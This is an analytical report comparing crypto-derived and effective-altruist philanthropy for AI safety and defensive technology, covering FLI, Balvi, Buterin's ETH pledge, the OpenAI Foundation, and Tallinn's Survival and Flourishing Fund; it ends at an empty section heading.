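At least half of the $372.7 million therefore went to two new affiliates. The Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaking body that FLI's leaders set up in 2022, had no employees, and its four directors all sat on FLI's five-member board. Siviq's copy of its return for that year shows $163.3 million in revenue, $162.6 million of it from related organisations. Its only grant was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It ended the year with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and private companies.

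By then, the Future of Life Foundation had received $25.0 million and spent nothing, according to its tax return, also on Siviq.

Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, is the only recipient in the table with no apparent tie to FLI. Its $161,865 is crypto money that went to the largest EA donors, so someone adding up the totals carelessly could count it as both crypto and EA funding.

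The $180.9 million with no named recipient is harder to explain. It could plausibly be a large foreign transfer, since the return should name any US charity that received a grant. Lightcone's return lists an affiliate in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, whose main activity is "grantmaking", and FLI's return would show a transfer to it only as money sent to Europe. The data sites may also have dropped an entry, and these filings don't show which explanation is right.

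FLI has described the transfers in general terms. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the "vast majority" of the money went to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. This fits what Lightcone did in 2022. However, the traceable payments into donor-advised funds total only about $20 million: $10 million from FLI in 2021 and $10 million from Lightcone in 2022.

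### Grants that FLI recommended but didn't pay for directly

Donor-advised funds complicate the later years as well. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists at least $8.6 million in grants under the heading "Amount Recommended", including $1.86 million for FAR.AI, $1.4 million for the model-testing team at the Alignment Research Center, and $500,000 for Redwood Research. None of these three appears in FLI's tax return for 2023, which lists only four US recipients: Lightcone ($6.5 million), Improve the News ($2.1 million), the grant intermediary CAF America ($292,264) and The Future Society ($35,000, though FLI had recommended $365,000).

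The most likely reason is that a donor-advised fund made the payments on FLI's advice, which is what "recommended" normally means in this context. Another affiliate may have made some of them. Looking up the fund's host wouldn't help much, because a community foundation's tax return doesn't show which donor recommended each grant.

FLI's total 2023 spending of $16.3 million is therefore an inaccurate measure of what the gift paid for. It includes the $6.5 million that went to Lightcone but had not yet been spent, and it leaves out most or all of the $8.6 million in recommended grants. If those grants went out that year, subtracting the first amount and adding the second gives about $18.4 million, which is close to the original total only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel.

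### Spending since 2023

After 2022, FLI no longer held much money of its own. It has relied on regular transfers, and its spending has grown. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 from its *Financial Statements*, which an auditor signed in June 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $9.2m | $7.3m | $26.7m |
| Own programmes and administration | $7.1m | $10.1m | $19.5m |
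| Total spending | $16.3m | $17.4m | $46.2m |
| Contributions received | $4.9m | $21.1m | $45.2m |

Almost all of the 2025 contributions in the bottom row came from the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45,197,838. All other donors together gave $36,821, so the total isn't evidence of successful fundraising. In 2024, $21.05 million of the $21.1 million in contributions arrived as investments, and ordinary gifts came to $86,620. The accounts don't name the donor of the investments, but it was almost certainly an affiliate, because FLI takes no government money and doesn't report the investments as an ordinary gift.

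The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page is consistent with this, reporting "limited fundraising" in 2025 and funds "functioning as an endowment" that covered the gap between income and spending. Counting Lightcone's $45.2 million as a new donation would count part of Buterin's 2021 gift twice.

Lightcone's later returns would show how much is left, but they are hard to find. In May 2026, Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation* still listed 2022 as the latest filing year, and Siviq's copy also ends in 2022. Even with the usual extension, the 2023 and 2024 returns were due by November 2025. The data sites may not have loaded them. US charities must show recent returns to anyone who asks.

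As a rough estimate, if Lightcone supplied the 2025 money and all the investments that FLI received in 2023 and 2024, about $70.5 million altogether, it would have about $84 million left. This counts the $147.7 million Lightcone had at the end of 2022 and the $6.5 million it received from FLI in 2023, but not investment returns, other income or grants to anyone else. The remaining money would cover less than two more years at the 2025 rate. The estimate also leaves out the $180.9 million with no named recipient, which another affiliate could hold.

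### $26.7 million in the accounts and $7.08 million on the website

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) audited and published grants for 2025 differ by $19.6 million. FLI gives an innocent explanation on its *2025 Grants* page, which "highlights some" of the institutional grants and points readers to separate pages for the many grants that came from calls for proposals. The eight projects it lists include a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy and a faith-based project in Utah on the ethics of AI. They are mostly grants to organisations, so it makes sense that research awards would be listed elsewhere.

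Adding up the separate pages would probably close much of the gap, but the totals wouldn't match exactly. FLI records a grant in its accounts when it makes an unconditional promise, usually when it notifies the recipient. It records a conditional grant only once the recipient has substantially met the conditions. A three-year research award could therefore appear in full on a programme page in 2025 while the accounts for that year include only the first part. Prizes and fellowships may also be in the accounts' separate line for "contracts and awards", which came to $2.0 million.

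Transfers to affiliates explained part of the gap in 2022, but they probably explain little of it in 2025. The note on related organisations in the 2025 accounts reports the grant from Lightcone and several small debts between affiliates, but no grants from FLI to its affiliates. Accounting rules require organisations to disclose large transactions of this kind, so most of the $26.7 million probably left the group.

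The two totals may also hardly overlap. In 2023, most of the grants in FLI's annual report were missing from its tax return. If a donor-advised fund also paid for all eight grants on the 2025 page, the $7.08 million would come on top of the $26.7 million, and FLI would have directed about $33.8 million. This seems unlikely, because by 2024 FLI was again paying several research and policy groups directly, including the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which received $1.5 million and is also on the 2025 page. The 2025 tax return should resolve much of this, since it will list the US recipients.

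For now, $26.7 million is the best figure for FLI's grants in 2025. The published page shows what some of the grants were for, but it leaves out almost three-quarters of the money.

### The figure to use in a yearly comparison

The same gift produces all of these totals:

| Way of measuring the gift | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Market value when it arrived | $666m | 2021 |
| Value as sold | about $500m | 2021–2022 |
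| "Grants" in FLI's accounts, at least half to affiliates | $373m | 2022 |
| FLI's total spending | $16m to $46m a year | 2023–2025 |
| FLI's grants in its accounts | $26.7m | 2025 |
| Grants on FLI's 2025 page | $7.08m | 2025 |

FLI's total spending, $46.2 million in 2025, is the best match for Coefficient Giving's yearly total. Coefficient Giving counts Good Ventures' money when it goes to an organisation that will use it, and nobody counts Moskovitz and Tuna's transfers of wealth into the foundation as giving to AI safety. Buterin's gift should likewise be counted when FLI spends it, ignoring its value in 2021 and the transfers between affiliates in 2022.

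A comparison of donors should include both the $26.7 million and the $19.5 million that FLI spent on its own staff, advertising, lawyers and other costs. In that comparison, the endowment from Buterin's gift corresponds to Good Ventures, and FLI corresponds to a research or policy group that Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving's grant to such a group also pays for the group's staff and publicity, and the whole amount counts. A comparison of grantmakers would use only the $26.7 million, because Coefficient Giving's grant totals leave out its own payroll.

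Coefficient Giving listed at most $409 million in AI grants for 2025, about nine times FLI's total spending and about 15 times its grants. Using the published page instead would raise the ratio to 58. The choice of year makes little difference, because both organisations grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's own count of its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was $168 million in 2024, about ten times FLI's spending of $17.4 million, and $351 million in 2025, about eight times FLI's $46.2 million.

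These ratios probably understate crypto funding slightly. At the end of 2025, FLI owed only $43,000 on the grants in its accounts, so it had paid out nearly all of the $26.7 million, whereas Coefficient Giving's total includes grants that it will pay over several years. FLI's accounts also exclude any spending by the Future of Life Foundation, the Geneva affiliate and the donor-advised funds. But some of FLI's money goes to causes other than AI. In 2024, at least $789,000 of its $6.3 million in US grants went to research on nuclear war and to biodiversity.

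The whole $46.2 million counts as crypto funding if money is classified by its source. That money is much weaker evidence of what d/acc donors want to fund, because Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions and broke with the institute in 2026.

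## Announcements and blockchain records of defensive-technology money

FLI's accounts cover only part of what Buterin has given away. For the rest, outsiders depend mostly on his own posts, news reports about them, and the public Ethereum blockchain. These sources are available much sooner than a tax return, often on the day the money moves. But posts usually give the amount promised and the blockchain records the amount transferred, either of which can differ a lot from what a laboratory eventually received.

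### Balvi's two rounds of $100 million

Balvi got most of its announced money from the same SHIB windfall as FLI. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the Polygon blockchain, started CryptoRelief in April 2021. CryptoRelief sold SHIB from its own batch and later returned part of the proceeds to Buterin for him to give away.

CryptoRelief granted Vitalik Buterin $100 million in January 2022, according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*. In June 2023 it gave him another $90 million, and he added $10 million of his own, Unchained reported. These were separate rounds, though each came to $100 million. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research* quotes Buterin's own post, which says that CryptoRelief had allocated $100 million the year before and that he and Nailwal had now decided on "$100m more". The total is $200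 million, with $190 million from the SHIB gift and $10 million from Buterin.

Blockworks reports that CryptoRelief has paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. That total presumably includes its grants to Buterin, so adding it to Balvi's grants would count up to $190 million twice.

CryptoRelief also kept some money for India. At the time of the second round, its website listed about $293 million in cryptocurrency and $20 million in the bank, according to Unchained. Subtracting the $90 million for Buterin leaves about $223 million. This is consistent with Nailwal's statement, which Haig reports in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, that more than $200 million remained for work in India. Nailwal hoped the money would improve the country's medical research, so some of it might count as pandemic defence. Without a spending plan, though, it can't be converted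 into a yearly figure, and it is safer to leave it out.

Buterin wanted the second round to fund better ventilation, HEPA air filters and experimental ultraviolet disinfection, and he compared clean air with the clean water that ended cholera epidemics. Grantees had to make as much of their research open source as was viable, which fits d/acc closely because it stops one company or government from controlling the results. Buterin also wanted research on long Covid, which he thinks comes from virus that persists in the body. A treatment for long Covid would mainly help people who are already ill, so even within Balvi some of the money is only loosely connected to defence against a future attack.

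### What Balvi has paid out

The named grants are much smaller than the funding rounds. According to CoinGape, Balvi's first grants included $2.5 million for the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), which develops open-source vaccines. Million Miner's *Vitalik Buterins fund donates 15m in USD to airborne pathogen research* (2023) describes two early rounds that together gave over $15 million to more than ten projects, the largest of which received $5.3 million. The $15 million in the headline was a further grant to the University of California San Diego for a new institute studying how airborne microbes survive and travel as the climate changes.

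Those grants total a little over $30 million by March 2023, about 14 months after CryptoRelief's first $100 million, or about $26 million a year. That rate probably understates the fund's lifetime average, since a new fund needs time to find projects and may not announce every grant.

No yearly payout figures have appeared since then, so the only way to get a rate for later years is to divide a total by the number of years. That total could be either the $200 million in announced commitments or the more than $400 million that Gitcoin says Balvi and Kanro together distributed.

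| What is averaged | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants reported by March 2023 | over $30m | 14 months | about $26m |
| Announced commitments to Balvi | $200m | 4 to 5 years | $40m to $50m |
| Gitcoin's total for Balvi and Kanro | over $400m | 4 to 5 years | $80m to $100m |

The $40 million to $50 million in the middle row is the most useful figure for Balvi alone, but it depends on the fund having spent all the money from both rounds by now. Gitcoin's total of $400 million is some reason to think that most of that money has been spent. The total is twice as large as the two rounds, so Kanro must have spent a lot, or Balvi must have received money that the 2022 and 2023 announcements didn't cover. Some of the $400 million may be investments rather than gifts. If a quarter of it were, the average in the bottom row would fall to $60 million to $75 million.

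These averages don't show how much Balvi gave in 2025. It could have spent both rounds by the end of 2024 and given almost nothing in 2025, or spent slowly at first and given far more than the average in 2025.

Even so, the averages are large compared with other funding for pandemic defence. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity figure was $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. If Balvi, Buterin's fund, gave $40 million to $50 million in each of those years, it was about the same size as the biggest EA funder in this area. The gap between the two sides is much wider for research on AI itself, where none of Balvi's named grants would count.

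### What a blockchain record proves

Anyone can look up a payment on Ethereum. Each wallet has an address that works like an account number, and every transaction record includes the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. Nobody can quietly change an old entry, so the ledger is better evidence of a transfer's amount and date than a press release.

A blockchain address has no name attached to it, so outsiders need other information, such as a statement by the owner, to connect it with a person. Buterin supplied this for the 2023 round by publishing the address of the wallet that would hold the money. It is a multi-signature wallet, which has several keys and requires a set number of them to approve each payment. Outsiders can use the ledger to prove that this wallet paid out $1 million on a certain day, but not to find out who recommended the payment or why.

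The reason for a transfer is harder to establish. If a donor's known wallet sends 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) to an address nobody recognises, the donor may have given the coins to a laboratory, sent them to an exchange to sell, or moved them to a second wallet of their own because they were worried about the security of the first. All three transfers would look the same on the ledger.

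The blockchain sometimes shows whether a donor sold his coins. If he sells through a decentralised exchange, a program that runs on the blockchain itself, the same transaction puts another currency into his wallet, so anyone can see that it was a sale. An ordinary exchange pools its customers' coins and pays them in dollars through a bank, so the public record ends when the coins reach the exchange. Many grants also pass through an ordinary exchange, because a university that pays salaries in dollars needs dollars. The final payment is then a bank transfer that only the donor, the university and their banks can see.

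Regranted money also appears on the ledger twice. CryptoRelief's $90 million appears once when it moves to Buterin's wallet and again as it moves from there to laboratories, so adding up every transfer could count it as $180 million.

CryptoSlate's *Inside Vitalik's 256 ETH grants* describes a small donation by Buterin of 256 ETH to Session and SimpleX Chat, two messaging projects that try to hide both what people say and who they are talking to. The ledger can confirm that the coins moved, but the announcement is needed to show that they were a donation and that the recipients were developers of private messaging tools. At early 2026 prices, the gift would be worth roughly $500,000 to $700,000.

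Combining blockchain records with announcements could also produce a much better figure for Balvi than a five-year average. A researcher would list the 2025 outgoing payments from the published wallet address, remove any that went to exchanges or to other wallets under Buterin's control, and match the rest with announcements from laboratories. The matched payments would give a minimum for that year's grants, and adding the unmatched ones would give something close to a maximum. Payments from Balvi's other wallets or bank accounts would still be missing.

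### The 16,384 ETH that Buterin set aside in 2026

In January 2026 Buterin withdrew 16,384 ETH from his holdings to spend over the next few years on open and secure technology, including biotechnology as well as software and hardware that users can check for themselves. Value The Markets' *Vitalik Buterin's Recent ETH Sales* also describes the withdrawal as support for "open, secure, and verifiable" projects. The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, was reducing its spending at the time, and Blockchain News presents his later ETH sales as partly a response to those cuts.

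The withdrawal was worth about $44.7 million when he announced it, which implies a price of about $2,728 per coin. The price then fell. It was $1,957 before one drop in February and $1,856 after it, according to Value The Markets, and about $2,032 when Blockchain News reported on the sales. The same 16,384 coins are worth a different amount at each price:

| Price of one ETH | Value of 16,384 ETH | Per year over three years | Per year over five years |
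|---|---|---|---|
| $2,728 (at the announcement) | $44.7m | $14.9m | $8.9m |
| $2,032 (around the reported sales) | $33.3m | $11.1m | $6.7m |
| $1,856 (after the February drop) | $30.4m | $10.1m | $6.1m |

The yearly figure depends more on the choice of period than on the price. Using the lowest price in the table instead of the highest cuts it by about a third, while spreading the money over five years instead of three cuts it by 40%. Together, the two changes reduce it from $14.9 million to $6.1 million.

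A grant's dollar value depends on the price when the coins are sold, so the $44.7 million figure is right only if Buterin sold everything on the day of the announcement. If he sold in February, the pledge raised about $30 million to $33 million. If he still holds some of the coins, its value keeps changing, by up to about $1.6 million for every $100 change in the price of ETH.

Buterin sold over 19,000 ETH in February, according to Blockchain News, which is at least 2,600 more than he had set aside. At $2,032 each, 19,000 coins would bring in $38.6 million, or $5.3 million more than the pledge. He may have sold all the pledged coins and used the extra sales to pay for something else, or he may have sold other coins and kept some of the pledged ones. The ledger can't show which happened, because one ETH is interchangeable with another and the pledge is a statement about how he will use his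 money.

Even a confirmed sale wouldn't show that anyone received a grant, because a donor can hold the proceeds for years in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the value of a dollar. A yearly comparison should therefore leave out the sales, just as it leaves out Moskovitz and Tuna's transfers into Good Ventures.

These valuation problems are smaller than those with SHIB. ETH trades in much larger amounts, so a sale of $33 million is unlikely to move the price much. Value The Markets links the drop to $1,856 to President Trump's announcement of higher tariffs. The SHIB figures vary far more. Haig values the SHIB that Buterin destroyed, 90% of his holdings, at over $6 billion. At the same price, the 10% Buterin gave away would have been worth about $700 million, yet Blockworks values CryptoRelief's share alone at $1 billion. The most likely explanation is that Haig and Blockworks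 used prices from different days. Balvi's second round avoided the problem because CryptoRelief paid its $90 million in USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

A reasonable yearly estimate for the pledge is about $10 million, with a range of $6 million to $15 million. Coefficient Giving's listed AI grants for 2025 were more than 20 times the top of that range. Even this comparison overstates Buterin's AI safety grants, because the pledge covers much besides AI safety and he may use part of it to buy shares in companies.

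The pledge is a poor guide to what he could give in future. Value The Markets puts his remaining holdings at over 224,000 ETH, then worth about $429 million and almost 14 times the number of coins he set aside, so one more announcement could multiply the total. The wealthy donors behind the EA funders could also greatly increase their giving, so a comparison of yearly giving has to exclude unspent wealth on both sides.

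### Smaller programmes, and why shares are different from grants

Buterin's donations make up by far the largest share of publicly reported d/acc giving. Several smaller programmes also support defensive technology, though not all are funded by crypto.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early work in science and technology, typically makes grants of $30,000 to $100,000, enough to pay one researcher for several months or a year. Fifty such grants a year would total $1.5 million to $5 million, so the programme would have to be much larger than that to affect the comparison. The grants may matter a good deal to the recipients, many of whose projects would be too small for Coefficient Giving to assess individually.

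The Ethereum Foundation's grants are harder to use because its list for the last quarter of 2025 (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) gives each grant's category, project, recipient and description, but not the amount. The first entries are for hackathons and community events. One, a student hackathon at the University of California, Berkeley, had both AI and "web3" (blockchain applications) among its themes. Someone searching for crypto money going to AI would find this entry, but a hackathon isn't AI safety research and probably isn't defensive technology. Grants for cryptography or security would be more relevant, but nobody could add them up without the amounts.

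Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people start businesses and invests in them, runs a programme called def/acc for founders working on defensive technology. Its name and aim are similar to those of Buterin's d/acc, but Entrepreneurs First takes shares in the companies it backs, so its money is investment rather than grants.

Halcyon Futures both donates and invests money. The UK AI Security Institute names it as one of the first backers of the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research, but doesn't state how much it contributed. Halcyon also took part in a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, according to Code Mastery Centre's *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025). The contribution is philanthropy and the investment is a purchase of shares, but a database that recorded only money leaving Halcyon would treat them the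 same way. There is no public yearly total for Halcyon or the Entrepreneurs First programme.

Investments like the Red Queen Bio deal are also easy to miscount because they involve several investors. OpenAI led the round, and Halcyon and two investment firms, Cerberus Ventures and Fifty Years, also took part. The $15 million is their combined investment, so it would be wrong to list it all under OpenAI, and worse to list it once under each investor. The same applies to the $30 million raised by Valthos, a biosecurity software company that OpenAI backed in October 2025.

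OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a member of its board, were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio because they had earlier invested in a related company, Helix Nano. They didn't take part in approving the deal. This arrangement isn't necessarily wrong, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon justified such investments on defensive grounds, citing the "resilience of the overall ecosystem". But it would be strange to count a deal in which executives hold shares together with a donation to a university.

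One fair way to handle investments is to count only the amount the investor expects to lose. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a company that makes air sensors, and expects the shares to be worth $700,000 in today's money because the market for sensors is small. The gift is then $300,000. If the investor expects to get the full $1 million back, the gift is zero, however useful the sensors turn out to be. Investors seldom publish what they expect to lose, so in practice the best solution is to keep equity in a separate column and leave it out of the main total.

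This rule probably has little effect on Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, since it still gives mainly through grants. It could remove a larger share of the crypto total, depending on how much Balvi and Kanro have invested.

### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants

The OpenAI Foundation is the biggest new source of money for defensive technology. It belongs to neither the d/acc and crypto group nor the effective-altruist one, but its AI resilience programme will fund much of what d/acc donors want.

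Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, compares AI with fire and electricity. Both were dangerous until people built protections, such as hydrants and building codes for fire, and insulated wires and circuit breakers for electricity. Zaremba argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI needs similar protections, but that society has only years to build them, while those for electricity took decades. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem.

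The programme starts with four areas:

- Bio-resilience covers ways to prevent, detect and resist engineered pandemics, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- Cyber-resilience is mainly for important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy.
- AI model safety includes alignment research, independent testing of models and public systems for checking that companies deploy them safely.
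- The work on young people begins with research into how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

The first two are close to d/acc, and Balvi also funds indoor air cleaning. The third is ordinary AI safety. Research on children and chatbots is hard to put in either category, but it would still count toward the programme's total.

Manifund correctly lists the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety giving in 2025 as zero, but the foundation did make other grants that year. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States in December. The fund's name could mislead someone searching for AI grants, because the money helps local nonprofits do their work and explore uses of AI and has little to do with preventing AI disasters.

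The best available figure for the programme is still the $130 million or more that Zaremba stated in June 2026. The foundation had not yet finalised those grants at that point, and it has not published how the money is divided among the four areas.

In early November, the recent items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page included announcements about new board members, health data and farming forecasts, but still no list of resilience grants. By contrast, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, named all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million from its community programme. The resilience list may be delayed for an ordinary reason, such as unfinished contracts, or some recipients may prefer not to advertise work on biological threats.

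At least one recipient has announced its own grant. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* reports $17.2 million from the foundation for its detection team, which looks for new pathogens by metagenomic sequencing. This method reads all the genetic material in a sewage sample or nasal swab, so it can detect a virus that isn't on any list of known threats. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three within a year, and to pay for nasal swabs in three more cities and more sequencing each week. The laboratory has been running well below capacity because the consumables are expensive.

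SecureBio's detection work is defensive technology by almost any definition. The organization also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, and this testing is the part of its work that most resembles AI safety research. The terms of the $17.2 million grant restrict the money to detection, so none of it pays for the testing. Coefficient Giving also supports the detection work.

If the $17.2 million belongs to the batch that Zaremba described, it is about 13% of the $130 million. Outsiders mostly don't know who received the remaining $113 million or so. The defensive part, biology and cybersecurity, could be anywhere from $17.2 million, if everything else went to model safety and young people, to nearly the whole $130 million. An even split among the four areas would put it at $65 million, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

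Even the low figure is more than Buterin's 16,384 ETH would provide in a year. The high figure is more than eight times the largest yearly amount in the table above, and larger than any of the averages for Balvi and Kanro. Sorting the money by use without including the foundation would therefore miss what may be the largest donor to defensive technology in 2026. But if its money were added to the d/acc side, d/acc donors would look much richer than they are.

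According to Zaremba's essay, the foundation also expects to invest more than $1 billion over the next year across several programmes, and $25 billion in AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead". Most of the $1 billion may go to other causes. For example, the foundation had already announced $100 million for life sciences in April, to help with diseases such as Alzheimer's. The $25 billion has no end date and no published split between resilience and life sciences, so it can't be turned into a yearly figure.

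OpenAI the company has made its own announcements, which are easy to confuse with the foundation's. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience. According to Scientific American, one grant goes to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, for an international system to share warnings about biosecurity threats from AI. The company funds these grants, so they don't come out of the foundation's $130 million.

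OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment in September 2026 to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. The commitment consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships. A hospital or water company may get real protection from this, but it can't use the subsidy to hire a researcher or buy a competitor's product, and the access may cost OpenAI far less than the price it puts on it. Like Nvidia's donated computing power, the commitment doesn't belong in a comparison of cash grants, even though it sounds as large as Coefficient Giving's whole AI programme for the year.

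## Donors who fit both groups

Several real donors resemble Mara, the invented donor who grew rich on cryptocurrency and calls herself an effective altruist. Two of them, Jaan Tallinn and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, together gave about $65 million in 2025. That is more than FLI spent that year, and it can count toward either the crypto or the effective-altruist total, depending on the sorting rule.

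### Where Tallinn's wealth came from

Tallinn made his first fortune as a co-founder and early engineer of Skype. He invested it in other technology companies, including DeepMind, an AI company, before Google bought it. By 2020 he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, as Kahn (2020) reported in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, then a new AI company, and he took part in its next round, which raised $580 million. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists the main investors in both rounds.

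How to classify his money by source therefore depends on whether "source" means the original fortune, which came from Skype, or the assets he would have to sell to pay for a grant. Those assets were mostly cryptocurrency in 2020 and could be Anthropic shares today.

Tallinn sometimes donates cryptocurrency directly instead of selling it first. He gave Faculty AI, a London company, 350 ETH in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $750,000 in total when he gave them. He told Kahn that selling the coins first would have created a capital gains tax bill and left less to donate. The gift paid for research into making today's AI systems fairer, more private and easier to understand. That research had nothing to do with decentralisation, so a donor's use of cryptocurrency isn't evidence of his beliefs.

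The best reason to class Tallinn as a crypto donor is that the price of ETH set his minimum giving for five years. He publicly committed to this minimum for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020). For 2024 it was 20,000 times the year's lowest ETH price of $2,100, or $42 million. If the price had fallen to $1,000 for a day, the minimum would have been only $20 million. He gave more than the minimum, funding $51 million in grants to organisations that would use the money, plus $2 million in administration and software, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

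That pledge has ended. Without a breakdown of his current holdings, outsiders can't tell how much of his 2025 giving came from coins and how much from shares.

Tallinn's aims are easier to classify. The priorities Manifund lists for him are mostly restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws, certificates for data centres, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants constructive work, including AI tools that make people smarter and controls built into hardware. Tallinn puts restrictions first, whereas Buterin accepts them only as stopgaps. Tallinn's fund supports "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life", which is close to effective altruism, though the phrase doesn't name the movement.

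### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals include

Tallinn gives much of his money through SFF. The fund takes applications and has a changing group of evaluators assess them, and then donors decide how much to pay. Its website has a chart of yearly totals, which can be compared with the amounts it announced for each grant round:

| Year | SFF's yearly total | Sum of the announced rounds |
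|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $33m | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $41m | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $35m | $34.9m |
| 2026 | about $64m | $63.6m (main round only) |

The 2023 figures differ because SFF's second announcement that year included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded. Subtracting it leaves $32.7 million, which matches the chart.

The gap in 2024 runs the other way. The chart shows $41 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $19.86 million for the main round and $4.1 million for a smaller round on AI hardware. The remaining $17 million must have gone out by other routes, probably including SFF's Initiative Committee, which chooses grants without waiting for applications. The chart's total is also $10 million below Tallinn's own count for the year, so a table that uses SFF's giving to represent Tallinn's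 can miss a fifth of what he gave.

The 2025 total has the opposite problem, because it includes money that may never be paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) splits the round into ordinary grants and about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money from other donors. SFF recommended $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, including a $1.39 million matching pledge. If the rate was one to one, MIRI had to raise another $1.39 million from other donors to collect the full pledge. Without any outside donations, the 2025 round would come to about $25 million.

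*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share of SFF's 2025 funding at about $29 million and biosecurity at about $2.5 million, with the rest spread over causes such as longevity, fertility and forecasting.

Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2025 round, so it is reasonable to treat that year's money as his. In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is funding $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46%. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, so classing all of SFF's 2026 money as crypto funding would be a serious mistake.

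The error is larger for some recipients because Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shares vary between Survival and Flourishing Fund grants. SecureDNA, which helps DNA suppliers screen their orders for dangerous sequences, is due $30,000 from Tallinn and $662,000 from Moskovitz. METR, which tests what AI models can do, is due up to $2.2 million, all from Tallinn and mostly as a matching pledge.

In its announcement for the second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) refers to several funders and calls Tallinn the largest. Part of the $33 million for 2023 therefore came from other funders, though Tallinn probably gave most of it. Manifund is wrong to describe the 2026 main round as SFF's first with more than one funder.

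Moskovitz's share could also be counted twice. It will appear in both funders' totals if he pays it through Good Ventures and it is included in Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026. If he pays from his own account, it will be in addition to that $1 billion.

The names of SFF's grant tracks could mislead someone looking for d/acc money. The "Freedom Track" sounds related to d/acc because decentralised technology is supposed to protect freedom. Its evaluators recommended $31.22 million in 2026, about half the round and the most of any track. But the track's evaluators in 2025 recommended more for MIRI ($1.56 million) than for any other organisation. MIRI advocates a global halt to AI development, which would need the strong central authorities that Buterin wants to avoid. SFF acknowledged that evaluators had often crossed track boundaries in 2025, which made the distinctions less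 meaningful.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was an effective-altruist funder whose money came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried said he had set out to get rich in order to give the money away. For a few months in 2022, the fund looked as if it might become one of the largest in the field. According to its launch post in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could spend up to $1 billion.

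Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. About $32 million of its grants between February and August, or roughly a fifth, went to AI safety. That was more than the $18.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed for all purposes in all of 2022.

Other grants would be classified differently if sorted by use. HelixNano, a biotechnology company later connected with Red Queen Bio, received $10 million to work on a vaccine against every Covid variant, which could count as defensive technology. The fund also gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview. Some of that money may later have gone to AI safety groups under Longview's name.

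FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Some recipients never got the money they were promised, and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy could demand the return of recent payments. The $32 million therefore better reflects what was awarded than what researchers were able to keep.

The recoveries took years. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reports that FTX agreed to two settlements in October 2024, worth about $21 million together. Of this, $12.77 million was money in FTX's accounts at Evolve Bank, not returned donations. The other $8 million or so came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and no public breakdown shows how much of it was meant for AI safety. A careful compiler would still subtract any returned money from the 2022 total.

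The Future Fund affects older totals but not a comparison for 2025. It is also a warning that this kind of money can disappear quickly.

### Macroscopic and its FTX tokens

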